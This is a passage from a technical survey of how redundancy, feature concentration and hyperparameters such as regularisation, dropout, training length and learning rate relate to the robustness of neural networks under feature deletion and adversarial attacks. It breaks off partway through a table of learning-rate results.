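A deletion curve shows how accuracy falls as a model loses more of its features. A tester produces one as follows.

1. Rank the features, for example by the size of their weights.
2. In every test input, replace the top-ranked feature with a default value, such as zero or the feature's average.
3. Measure accuracy without retraining the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next feature until none are left.

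The area under the curve summarises the result in one number, which is larger when the model keeps its accuracy as more features are deleted. The default value that replaces deleted features matters because it can make the input unfamiliar. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail on it for that reason and not because the missing pixels were essential. Retraining after each deletion avoids this problem, but it shows whether the remaining features hold enough information for some model, not whether the original model uses them.

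A neural network has no single weight for each input feature, so testers often remove one feature at a time and treat the change in accuracy or loss as the network's reliance on that feature. This method understates reliance on a duplicated signal. If a classifier averages four copies of one measurement, removing any one copy leaves its accuracy unchanged, which suggests that it relies on none of them, even though removing all four reduces its accuracy to chance. In a linear model, the changes in the score from removing each feature add up to the full score, so the error appears only with measures such as accuracy. In a deeper network, other units can make up for a missing one, so changes in the loss can be misleading too.

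Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found redundancy among the internal units of a language model with 125 million parameters. Some of the units computed logical combinations such as "A and not B". One of these distinguished function words from content words, and removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats (units of log-likelihood based on the natural logarithm). But other units carried the same distinction. When Oskin removed the direction they shared from the layer's output, the loss rose 148 times as much as it did after removing a random direction of the same size. Removing the logical units from one layer at a time raised the loss by a total of about 3.5 nats across the separate tests, while removing them from all twelve layers at once raised it by 5.16 nats. People who test input features face the same problem, and when several features carry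 the same signal, they should remove those features together.

### Diffused redundancy

Unit redundancy concerns a network's internal parts instead of its inputs. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured it in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They picked a random subset of the layer's neurons, trained a new linear classifier on the activity of those neurons alone, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. If a layer has n neurons, and random subsets of f neurons are the smallest that reach a chosen share of the full accuracy on average, the diffused redundancy score is

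1 − f/n.

With the share set at 90%, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in this layer scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so about 205 randomly chosen neurons were enough. The same layer scored only 0.20 on a task with 102 kinds of flower. The score depends on the layer's width as well as the task, since it fell considerably when Nanda and colleagues retrained the model with a narrower layer.

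Because each subset of neurons gets a newly trained classifier, the score measures how much information the neurons share. It doesn't show whether the original network would still work with only the neurons in one subset.

### Redundancy measured as information

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, used it to define two averages for a set of n units X₁, …, Xₙ and a label Y:

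average redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y)

average vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other units) / I(X; Y).

Redundancy is the number of units that can individually supply a typical piece of information about the label. Vulnerability is the number of units that are each necessary to obtain a typical piece of that information. Three cases, each with three binary units, show the difference.

| Case | Average redundancy | Average vulnerability |
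|---|---|---|
| Every unit equals the label | 3 | 0 |
| One unit equals the label and the others are irrelevant | 1 | 1 |
| The label is 1 when an odd number of units are 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both averages can be zero at once. This happens, for example, when any two of three units determine the label but no single unit carries any information about it. The information then survives the loss of any one unit.

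Gutknecht and colleagues applied these measures to a small classifier of handwritten digits in which three of the hidden layers had five neurons each. A neuron's contribution to vulnerability predicted fairly well how much accuracy fell after its removal, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The match is imperfect because other neurons may hold the lost information in a form that the network's fixed weights don't use.

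The same formulas, applied to input features, describe the data rather than the model. If four copies of a measurement each determine the label, their average redundancy is 4 and their vulnerability is 0, even if a model puts all its weight on one copy and fails without it.

### Effective features from sparse autoencoders

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity, which researchers call superposition. To separate these patterns, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time.

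Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turned the result into a count of effective features. If pᵢ is pattern i's share of the total activity over many inputs, the count is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Like the effective number of features, F is 1 when one pattern has all the activity and 4 when four patterns share it equally. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F is 2.6, compared with 1.9 under the formula based on squares, because F weights small contributions more heavily.

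The count also depends on the autoencoder. When the penalty on the number of active patterns was too weak, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the count only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

### How the order of deletion changes the winner

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 31 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 31). They trained one network by an ordinary method and another by a modified method that gave each neuron in the first hidden layer a learning signal of the same size. Both networks learned the same algorithm. When they applied the effective-number formula to the strength of each neuron's outgoing connections, they got about 154 out of 256 neurons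 for the ordinary network and 254 for the modified one.

They then deleted neurons in several orders without retraining. In the table, "concentrated" is the ordinary network and "distributed" is the modified one.

| Order of deletion | Result | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | average accuracy while deleting up to 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Strongest connections first | average accuracy while deleting up to 80% | 33% | 58% |
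| Most harmful first | neurons deleted before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Weakest connections first | share deleted before accuracy fell below 90% | 62% | 20% |

The distributed network withstood random and targeted damage better, but the concentrated network could lose three times as many of its weakest neurons without harm, because about 84 of its neurons had almost no outgoing connections. Deleting only the weakest neurons would have made the concentrated network look more redundant.

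The concentrated network was slightly more accurate on held-out sums, at 99.8% against 97.6%, so a search based on held-out accuracy would have picked it. In wider networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, both training methods reached 99.8%, so held-out accuracy could not have distinguished them, even though the effective numbers were 332 and 2,046.

This gives the concentration claim some support inside a network, but the hyperparameters that people usually tune had little effect on concentration. The effective number stayed between about 136 and 161 across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths (weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step). Concentration depended on the size of each neuron's learning signal relative to the decay. A neuron with a weak signal shrank until the network hardly used it. Giving each neuron its own scaling factor prevented this.

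### Why dropout raises some measures and lowers others

Dropout sets the outputs of a random selection of units to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The fraction of units dropped is a hyperparameter that people often tune. Its effect on redundancy depends on how redundancy is measured.

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic redundancy | neurons that each hold the same information | rises |
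| Average vulnerability | neurons that the information can't do without | falls about a hundredfold |
| Effective number from outgoing connections | neurons with substantial connections | rises |
| Effective features from sparse autoencoders | different features that the layer holds | falls by up to half |

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) studied networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. One task was to copy the first of two input bits, and the other was to decide whether the bits differed. Dropout made the hidden neurons more redundant in both tasks. With dropout, a network trained to copy the bit could lose more than half its neurons before its performance fell, but one trained to compare the bits still failed quickly after losing the neurons whose information was useful only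 in combination with that of others.

In the digit classifier of Gutknecht and colleagues, dropout that silenced one random neuron of a layer at each training step cut that layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100. Average redundancy rose only moderately, and only in one of the three layers. Removing a neuron lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8% to 16.9% before dropout, depending on the layer, and by less than 0.3% after it. Accuracy with all neurons present hardly changed, so tuning for validation accuracy would not have favored the more tolerant network.

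Bereska and colleagues trained networks on three tasks that each involved deciding whether an odd number of four input bits were 1. As the dropout rate rose, the number of effective features fell. They propose that dropout makes a network store each feature in several neurons, which leaves less room for other features. For example, a layer of twelve neurons might go from storing twelve features once each to storing four features three times each. The number of effective features fell most sharply in narrow networks, which have less room, and this fits their explanation.

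Accuracy on these puzzles also fell as the dropout rate rose. Tuning for accuracy would therefore have favoured little or no dropout, which kept the most features but probably the fewest copies of each.

Nanda and colleagues found that penalising neurons for behaving alike made no difference to diffused redundancy, although one would expect a reduction. They suggest that this redundancy may be inevitable when the final layer is wide enough.

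### Redundant units and redundant inputs

A network can have many spare units and still depend on a single input. If a hundred hidden neurons all copy one sensor reading, the network can lose ninety-nine of them, but it fails when the sensor does. Conversely, a network with a single hidden neuron that averages fifty thermometers can lose most of the thermometers, but it fails if it loses the neuron.

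In the networks that add two numbers, spreading the computation over 254 neurons protects it against the loss of neurons but not against the loss of an input. When one of the two numbers is missing, the best any network can do is guess among 31 equally likely answers. Sager and colleagues therefore claim robustness only to the deletion of neurons.

In the copying task, Proca and colleagues found that dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers but reduced the redundant information that the network took from its inputs, because the network learned to ignore the second bit. That bit was irrelevant to the task, so ignoring it did no harm. But the result means that we can't use redundancy among hidden units alone to tell whether tuning makes a model depend on fewer inputs.

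### Feature counts and adversarial attacks

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might make networks vulnerable because an attacker could exploit interference between overlapping features. If so, adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss, should reduce the number of features a network packs into its neurons.

Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on pictures of digits, clothing and common objects. Adversarial training sometimes reduced the number of effective features and sometimes increased it. The count rose to as much as double its original value when networks had two classes to distinguish, but fell by up to 60% when they had ten. The change also depended on network size. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In the deeper ResNet-18, early layers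 lost up to half their features and late layers gained up to four times as many.

These results contradict the idea that greater robustness always requires fewer features. They don't show whether the number of features affects robustness, because adversarial training changes many things about a network at once. Bereska and colleagues say that answering this would require changing the amount of superposition directly and then measuring robustness. Diffused redundancy was higher in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one, but for the same reason, that comparison can't show whether shared information among neurons protects against attacks.

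### Robust accuracy and the smallest successful change

Robustness is easier to measure by altering inputs than by examining units. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, because the results at one budget may not hold at another. For example, one model might have 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and 20% at 0.3, while another has 70% and 50%. Testing at only one of these budgets would not show that the curves cross.

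A second measure is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model give a wrong answer. For a linear classifier, this is the signed score divided by the dual norm of the weights. If inputs the model already gets wrong count as zero, the median of these sizes is the perturbation budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, so the median summarises the curve of robust accuracy against budget in a single number.

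Tests with random noise provide little evidence about rare failures. As Carlini and colleagues note, if a system fails once in a billion random trials, the chance of seeing a failure in a million trials is under 0.1%. An adversary who searches for failures may still find one quickly.

### Weak attacks and masked gradients

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input affects the loss. The attack takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the input back within the allowed perturbation size if the step went too far, and repeats. If it finds no wrong answer, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

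Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, developed an attack that starts from an input the model gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original input. They compared it with two earlier attacks on two classifiers of handwritten digits. One classifier had undergone adversarial training, and the other used a method that can prove robustness for some inputs. The table shows the median size of the smallest successful L2 change each attack found.

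| Attack | Adversarially trained | Provable method |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 3.24 | 2.78 |
| DDN | 1.59 | 1.95 |
| Boundary-following | 1.15 | 1.62 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack made the adversarially trained model look almost three times as robust as the boundary-following attack did. It also made that model look more robust than the other, whereas the stronger attacks reversed the order. Even 1.15 is only an upper limit, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

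Attacks can also fail because of masked gradients, which occur when the gradient gives no useful direction even though a small change to the input would produce a wrong answer. One defence trained a digit classifier at a high softmax temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before they are converted into probabilities. At the normal temperature, the network gave probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost disappeared. Its designers reported 99.06% accuracy against attackers who could change up to 112 pixels, but Brendel and colleagues list 3.6% as the best independent result for that limit. For another defence, logit pairing, accuracy fell from a claimed 27.9% to 0.6%.

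This matters when comparing hyperparameters, because many of them affect the size of a network's scores. Suppose a logistic classifier gives an input a signed score of 10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99995 for the correct answer. Doubling all the weights and the constant raises the score to 20 and the probability to 0.999999998, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. If software calculates the gradient from the difference between this probability and 1, it gets exactly zero, so the attack can't start. The classifier looks more robust, although doubling doesn't change its answer on any input. A weaker weight penalty or longer training can produce the same false appearance of robustness by making the scores larger.

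Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs of a failed attack:

- An attack with many small steps does no better than one with a single step.
- Accuracy stays well above chance even when the budget is very large.
- Attacks that don't use gradients succeed on inputs where gradient attacks fail.
- Inputs altered to fool another model work better than a direct attack.

They also recommend running several different attacks and counting an input as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them. If one attack causes errors on inputs 1 to 30 out of 100 and another causes errors on inputs 21 to 50, accuracy is 70% under each attack alone but 50% under both.

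AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, applies this rule with a fixed set of four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two follow gradients with automatically adjusted steps but use different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The last alters random square patches and uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients don't stop it. Because nobody has to choose settings for each model, results from different laboratories are easier to compare. But a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to a new defence, and Carlini and colleagues insist that testers design attacks for each model they test.

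### Corruption error and relative degradation

The mean corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, is a common measure of robustness to blur, noise and similar damage. They applied 15 types of corruption to photographs at five levels of severity. For each type, the tester adds up a model's error rates over the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the reference. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. Dividing by the reference stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

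This score can improve just because a model makes fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from the corrupted error for both the model and the reference before dividing. A simpler measure with the same purpose is relative degradation:

(clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy.

Relative scores have the opposite weakness, since a drop in clean performance can improve them. The table shows this with hypothetical models and a single type of corruption. Lower is better in the last three columns.

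| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| A | 75% | 40% | 75% | 88% | 47% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 85% | 45% | 69% | 100% | 47% |

B has the best relative scores, but A is the better choice for accuracy because it gets just as many corrupted images right and many more clean ones. C loses 40 points under corruption, as many as the reference, but has the lowest corruption error because it started from a higher clean accuracy. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same answer to every input has a relative degradation of zero if each class is as common in the corrupted set as in the clean set.

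The same problem arises with prompt-sensitivity scores for language models, which measure how much results vary when a question is reworded. A model that is always wrong shows no variation. Effective robustness is meant to avoid this problem by comparing a model's accuracy on perturbed data with the accuracy that other models with the same clean score usually reach. For choosing between two hyperparameter settings, the clean and perturbed accuracies are more informative than their ratio, because they show whether a setting gained accuracy on perturbed inputs or only lost it on clean ones.

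## Why the best regularisation strength differs for clean and perturbed inputs

Regularisation is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early. For ridge regression, one can calculate the penalty strength that minimises standard risk and the one that minimises robust risk. The two often differ, and the penalty that minimises robust risk is usually stronger.

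### Ridge regression without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied data that seem to need no penalty at all. The d features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The outcome follows a linear rule y = w\*·x exactly, where the true weights w\* have length 1, and there are more features than training examples. Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise

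(1/n) · Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₂².

Many different weight vectors fit such training data perfectly, and as λ approaches 0, ridge regression picks the shortest of them.

The adversary may add any perturbation δ of L2 length up to ε, as long as w\*·δ = 0. The perturbation therefore never changes the correct outcome, so a model with the true weights w\* would be perfectly robust. To find the robust risk of other weights w, we split w into a part parallel to w\* and a part orthogonal to it. We write A for the squared error of the parallel part and B for the squared length of the orthogonal part, which is zero for the true weights.

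1. On a clean input, the prediction error is normally distributed with variance A + B, so the standard risk is A + B.
2. The adversary can exploit only the part across w\*. It can increase the size of any error by ε√B.
3. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging over inputs gives a robust risk of A + (1 + ε²)B + ε√(8/π) · √(B(A + B)).

Standard risk weights A and B equally, while robust risk gives more weight to B. A penalty that raises A slightly more than it lowers B therefore makes clean predictions worse but can still reduce the harm from an attack.

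### A worked example

The penalty has opposite effects on A and B because the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, ridge regression misses a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the true weight. In large datasets, A is the square of the average fraction missed, and B is the variance of that fraction across directions.

Suppose there are twice as many features as examples. The training inputs have no variance in half of the directions, so the model misses all of the true weight there, whatever λ is. With λ close to 0, it misses nothing in the other half, so the average share missed is 0.5, the variance of the shares is 0.25, and A and B are both 0.25. With a larger λ, the model also misses some of the weight in the other half, which raises the average share but lowers the variance.

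The exact values depend on m, the average of 1/(s + λ) over all directions, and m′, the average of 1/(s + λ)². Donhauser and colleagues use known results about large random matrices to calculate both. With γ = d/n and q = √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ),

m = (q − (1 − γ + λ)) / (2γλ) and m′ = (γm² + m) / q.

Then A = λ²m² and A + B = λ²m′. For γ = 2 and λ = 0.3:

- q = √(0.49 + 2.4) = 1.7
- m = (1.7 + 0.7) / 1.2 = 2
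- m′ = (8 + 2) / 1.7 = 5.882
- A = 0.09 × 4 = 0.360
- A + B = 0.09 × 5.882 = 0.529, so B = 0.169.

At ε = 0.4, the robust risk is 0.748, the sum of the standard risk (0.5294), ε²B (0.0271) and a cross term (0.1912). The table shows the same calculation for other penalty strengths.

| λ | A | B | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.4 | Robust risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 | 1.314 |
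| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 1.202 |
| 0.3 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.529 | 0.748 | 1.177 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 | 1.106 |

Standard risk is lowest as λ approaches 0, while robust risk at ε = 0.4 is lowest near λ = 0.2. With 1,000 clean validation examples, a search would usually choose λ close to 0, the less robust setting. Its standard risk is 0.017 lower than at λ = 0.2, and a paired comparison between the two has a standard error of about 0.006.

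However, the robustness lost at ε = 0.4 is small, at under 3% of the robust risk. At ε = 1 a stronger penalty helps more, but only because the attack is so damaging. As λ grows, the robust risk keeps falling towards 1, the risk of a model that always predicts zero.

Real outcomes contain noise, so some penalty reduces risk on clean data too. Noise of variance σ² adds σ²γ(m − λm′) to both the standard risk and B. With σ² = 0.2 and γ = 2, standard risk reaches its minimum of 0.622 at λ = 0.4, while robust risk at ε = 0.4 is lowest at about λ = 1.3. Increasing λ from 0.4 to 1.3 lowers robust risk from 0.903 to 0.861 but raises standard risk to 0.661. Tuning on clean data therefore selects a penalty less than a third as strong as the best one under this attack.

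Because the input distribution is the same in every direction, the risks are identical whether the true rule w\* puts all its weight on one feature or spreads it over thousands. Concentrated reliance on a few features therefore doesn't explain why the metric-optimal setting is more fragile here.

### The same question for classifiers

In the noiseless regression example, the penalty works by making the weights shorter. It doesn't improve their direction, which is slightly further from w\* at λ = 0.3 than at λ close to 0. Rescaling a classifier's weights doesn't change its robustness, so shortening them alone would not help.

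Donhauser and colleagues found that a ridge penalty lowered both standard and robust risk for logistic regression trained against L∞ perturbations. Their simulations used 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and a true rule that depended on just one feature. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The benefit remained when they allowed only perturbations that left every label correct, so it can't be explained solely by label noise from perturbations that pushed examples across the true boundary.

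They suggest that the penalty makes the weights sparser. Without it, training maximises the smallest margin, which requires weight on many irrelevant features. With a strong penalty, training comes closer to maximising the average margin, which requires fewer features. The simulations fit this explanation, since robust risk rose and fell with the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm. The square of that ratio is the effective number of features, so the more robust classifiers relied on fewer features. Because the penalty also improved clean predictions, tuning λ on clean data would have moved it towards values that improve robustness.

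### Benign overfitting and adversarial risk

Noise can make the gap between standard and robust risk much larger than in the examples above. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies benign overfitting in linear regression, where the model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. This can happen when the inputs have very many low-variance features.

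For example, suppose a model has 1,000 training examples whose outcomes contain noise of variance 1, and 100,000 features with variance 0.001 each. The model can fit the noise by giving each feature a tiny weight. The squared length of these weights is about 1,000 / (100,000 × 0.001) = 10. On a new clean input, they add only about 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the squared error, because the features barely vary. But an adversary with an L2 budget of 1 can shift the prediction by √10, or about 3.2, by moving all the features in the harmful direction.

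Hao and Zhang allow the adversary any perturbation of L2 length up to α. They show that, averaged over training noise, the adversarial risk is at least the standard risk plus α²‖w‖₂², and at most twice that sum, so a model with a large weight norm can't be robust. They also prove that without regularisation (λ = 0), the standard risk approaches zero as the dataset grows, while the adversarial risk grows without limit unless the noise is very small.

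Their second theorem covers positive values of λ. As n grows,

standard risk(λ) / (‖w\*‖₂² · standard risk(0)) + adversarial risk(λ) / α² → ∞.

At least one of the two terms must therefore become arbitrarily large. If the true weights have a fixed length, the λ with the lowest standard risk keeps the first term bounded, because its standard risk is no higher than at λ = 0. Its adversarial risk must then grow without limit. A larger λ can keep adversarial risk stable, but its standard risk becomes arbitrarily many times higher than at λ = 0, although it may still approach zero more slowly.

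The theorem applies only when the feature variances and the true weights both fall off slowly and the noise is neither too small nor too large. If either the variances or the weights fall off quickly, a model that keeps only the most important features can be both accurate and robust, although it may be hard to know how many to keep. In one example that meets the conditions, the lower bound on the squared length of the weights at λ = 0 grows only as the fourth root of n, so raising it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data.

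The fragile model in this setting relies a little on each of a huge number of features, like the average of many weak features discussed earlier. The result requires noise because without it, the shortest weights that fit the data are never longer than the true weights, so adversarial risk can't grow without limit.

### When one penalty suits both

With unlimited data, a model could learn the true weights exactly. That would remove the conflict in the setting of Donhauser and colleagues, where the adversary can't exploit the true weights. The conflict may remain if the adversary can perturb the input in any direction, because it can then exploit even the true weights.

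Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, analysed this case for any norm. For an attack with budget r, they showed that one can get within a constant factor of the lowest possible robust risk by minimising

(excess standard risk of w) + r² · ‖w‖\*²,

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. For L2 attacks this is ridge regression with λ = r², and for L∞ attacks the penalty is the square of the sum of absolute weights. The lowest standard risk always corresponds to λ = 0, so the practical question is how much robustness one loses at that setting.

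For L2 attacks, whether accuracy conflicts with robustness depends on the length of the true weights. Suppose the kth most variable direction has variance k^(−β), with β above 1, and a squared true weight of k^(−δ). If δ is above 1, the squared length stays bounded however many directions there are. With δ = 2, it is about 1.6 for both 100 and 10,000 directions. The true weights are then as robust as any others, up to a constant factor, and accuracy doesn't conflict with robustness. If δ is 1 or less, the length keeps growing as directions are added. With δ = 0.5, the squared length is 18.6 for 100 directions and 198.5 for 10,000. Accurate models are then fragile under small attacks that less accurate models could withstand.

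The norm used to measure the perturbation also matters. If features have equal variance and the true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the squared length of the weight vector never exceeds 1.65, but the sum of the weights' absolute values grows without limit as features are added. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that a model with these weights is fragile under small L∞ attacks, even though other linear models would resist them.

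These results hold only up to constant factors, so they can fail to show which λ is best. For a single feature with variance 1, a true weight of 1, no noise and r = 0.3, the rule λ = r² gives a weight of 0.917 and a robust risk of 0.119, whereas the true weight gives a robust risk of only 0.09. The analysis also omits the errors from fitting a limited dataset, and those errors cause the conflict in the noiseless ridge example.

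### What limits the transfer to deep networks

All three analyses use an exact formula for the worst perturbation of a linear model. Deep networks have no such formula, and Donhauser and colleagues note that their proofs don't extend easily to non-linear models. Their regression results also assume inputs with equal variance in every direction, although they say the results could be extended to unequal variances. Photographs don't meet the equal-variance assumption because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

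Hao and Zhang extend their result for λ = 0 to networks with one hidden layer, but the layer must be so wide that training hardly moves the weights from their random starting values. Such a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, while an ordinary deep network learns its features during training. λ may also play a different role in a deep network, since weight decay there affects how quickly the network learns as well.

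### Training length as a regularisation setting

The number of training steps is easier to compare across linear models and deep networks. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights learns the high-variance directions first. Stopping early leaves the weights in low-variance directions close to zero, much as a ridge penalty does, so training longer acts like using a smaller λ.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tested how training length affects adversarially trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy peaked shortly afterwards and then fell, which they call robust overfitting. The table compares the checkpoint (saved copy of the network) that had the highest robust accuracy with the average over the last five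 epochs.

| Dataset and attack | Robust accuracy, best → final | Clean accuracy at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% → 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% → 68.9% | 88.7% → 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ 8/255 | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 128/255 | 43.2% → 37.5% | 62.5% → 60.1% |
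| ImageNet (1,000 classes), L∞ 4/255 | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

In the first four rows, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. Someone who chose between the two CIFAR-10 checkpoints under the L∞ attack by clean accuracy would have gained half a point of clean accuracy and lost more than eight points of robust accuracy. In the last two rows, both accuracies fell, so choosing by clean accuracy would have selected the more robust checkpoint. The ImageNet figures are less certain because robust accuracy still varied by about nine points between the final epochs.

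Selecting the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation data recovered nearly all of the loss. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured accuracy on attacked versions of them during training, and kept the checkpoint that scored highest. For a smaller network, this checkpoint had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. With 1,000 images, the standard error at this accuracy is about 1.6 points, but the sample was still large enough to detect a decline of this kind.

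Other forms of regularisation worked less well than early stopping when training ran to the end, even though the researchers tuned each one for robust accuracy. A penalty on squared weights reached 44.8% robust accuracy. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, reached 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, reached 50.9%. Only the combination of extra unlabelled images and early stopping, which reached 59.8%, clearly beat early stopping alone.

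The choice of checkpoint can also distort comparisons between training methods. TRADES, which balances clean and robust errors, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, and people regarded this as a large advance on ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% under the same attack when they picked its best checkpoint, as had been done for TRADES.

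Training longer affects robustness differently from using a larger network. Wider networks also lost robust accuracy late in training, but their best checkpoints were more robust than those of narrower ones. These experiments all used adversarial training, so they don't show how long to train a network without it.

### Overfitting or weak attacks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* that the decline has a different cause. As training goes on, the network changes in ways that make the training attack less effective, so it no longer learns from strong perturbations. In their clearest case, a network trained with a single-step attack, robust accuracy fell from 44.36% to 0% between epochs 20 and 21, just as the training perturbations became no more harmful than random noise. With a ten-step attack the decline was slower, from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch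 200. Strengthening the perturbations during training avoided most of the drop.

Rice and colleagues treat the sudden collapse under single-step training as a separate problem, because a stronger attack reveals it even on the training images. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same attack that the network trained against. The linear results show that overfitting can harm robustness without weak attacks, since the adversary there always finds the worst perturbation, but weak attacks could still contribute in deep networks. When choosing a checkpoint, it is safer to attack the validation images with a stronger method than the one used in training, because a validation attack that had weakened in the same way would miss the collapse.

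## Learning rate, weight decay and optimiser in image classifiers

Like training length, the learning rate, the strength of weight decay and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) can change a network's sensitivity to its input, even when the training data contains no perturbed images. For deep image classifiers, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### How these settings change sensitivity

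Weight decay keeps a network's weights smaller. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, so a small change to an image can grow as it passes through the network. If each of three layers can at most double a change, the output can change by up to eight times as much as the input. If weight decay reduces the factor per layer from 2 to 1.5, that limit falls to about 3.4 times. But, as in a linear classifier, smaller weights improve robustness only if they shrink the largest possible change in the score by a greater proportion than the score itself.

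High learning rates tend to produce smoother networks, in the sense that the loss changes little when the weights change slightly. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum in some direction and h is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so training settles there only if ηh is below 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is below 20, while with a rate of 0.001 the limit is 2,000.

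This tolerance partly carries over to inputs. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, adding δ to an input x has the same effect as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖₂² to W. A network that tolerates small changes to W should therefore tend to tolerate small changes to x, though not always, because low average curvature over the training images doesn't guarantee low curvature at each one. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) checked this link on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that lower learning rates gave higher curvature with respect to the input.

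Curvature matters because it lets the loss rise faster than the gradient alone would suggest. If the loss must rise by c to produce a wrong answer, and g is the length of its gradient at the input, the L2 size of the smallest harmful change is at least

c/g − 2σc²/g³,

where σ is the largest curvature. With c = 1 and g = 10, this guaranteed distance is 0.09 when σ is 5 and 0.06 when σ is 20.

The learning rate and optimiser also affect which features a network uses. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and both settings influence whether later training replaces those features.

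### Two attackers, two best learning rates

An attacker who can't see a network's weights has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains substitute networks, finds image changes that fool them, and uses the altered images against the target. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly sends images to the target and uses its outputs to choose the next change.

Zimmer and Karame tested transfer and query attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time. Both attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255 and used 1,000 test images. The transfer attack used ten substitute models, and the query attack was limited to 500 queries. The table shows results for single networks, averaged over three training runs.

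| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

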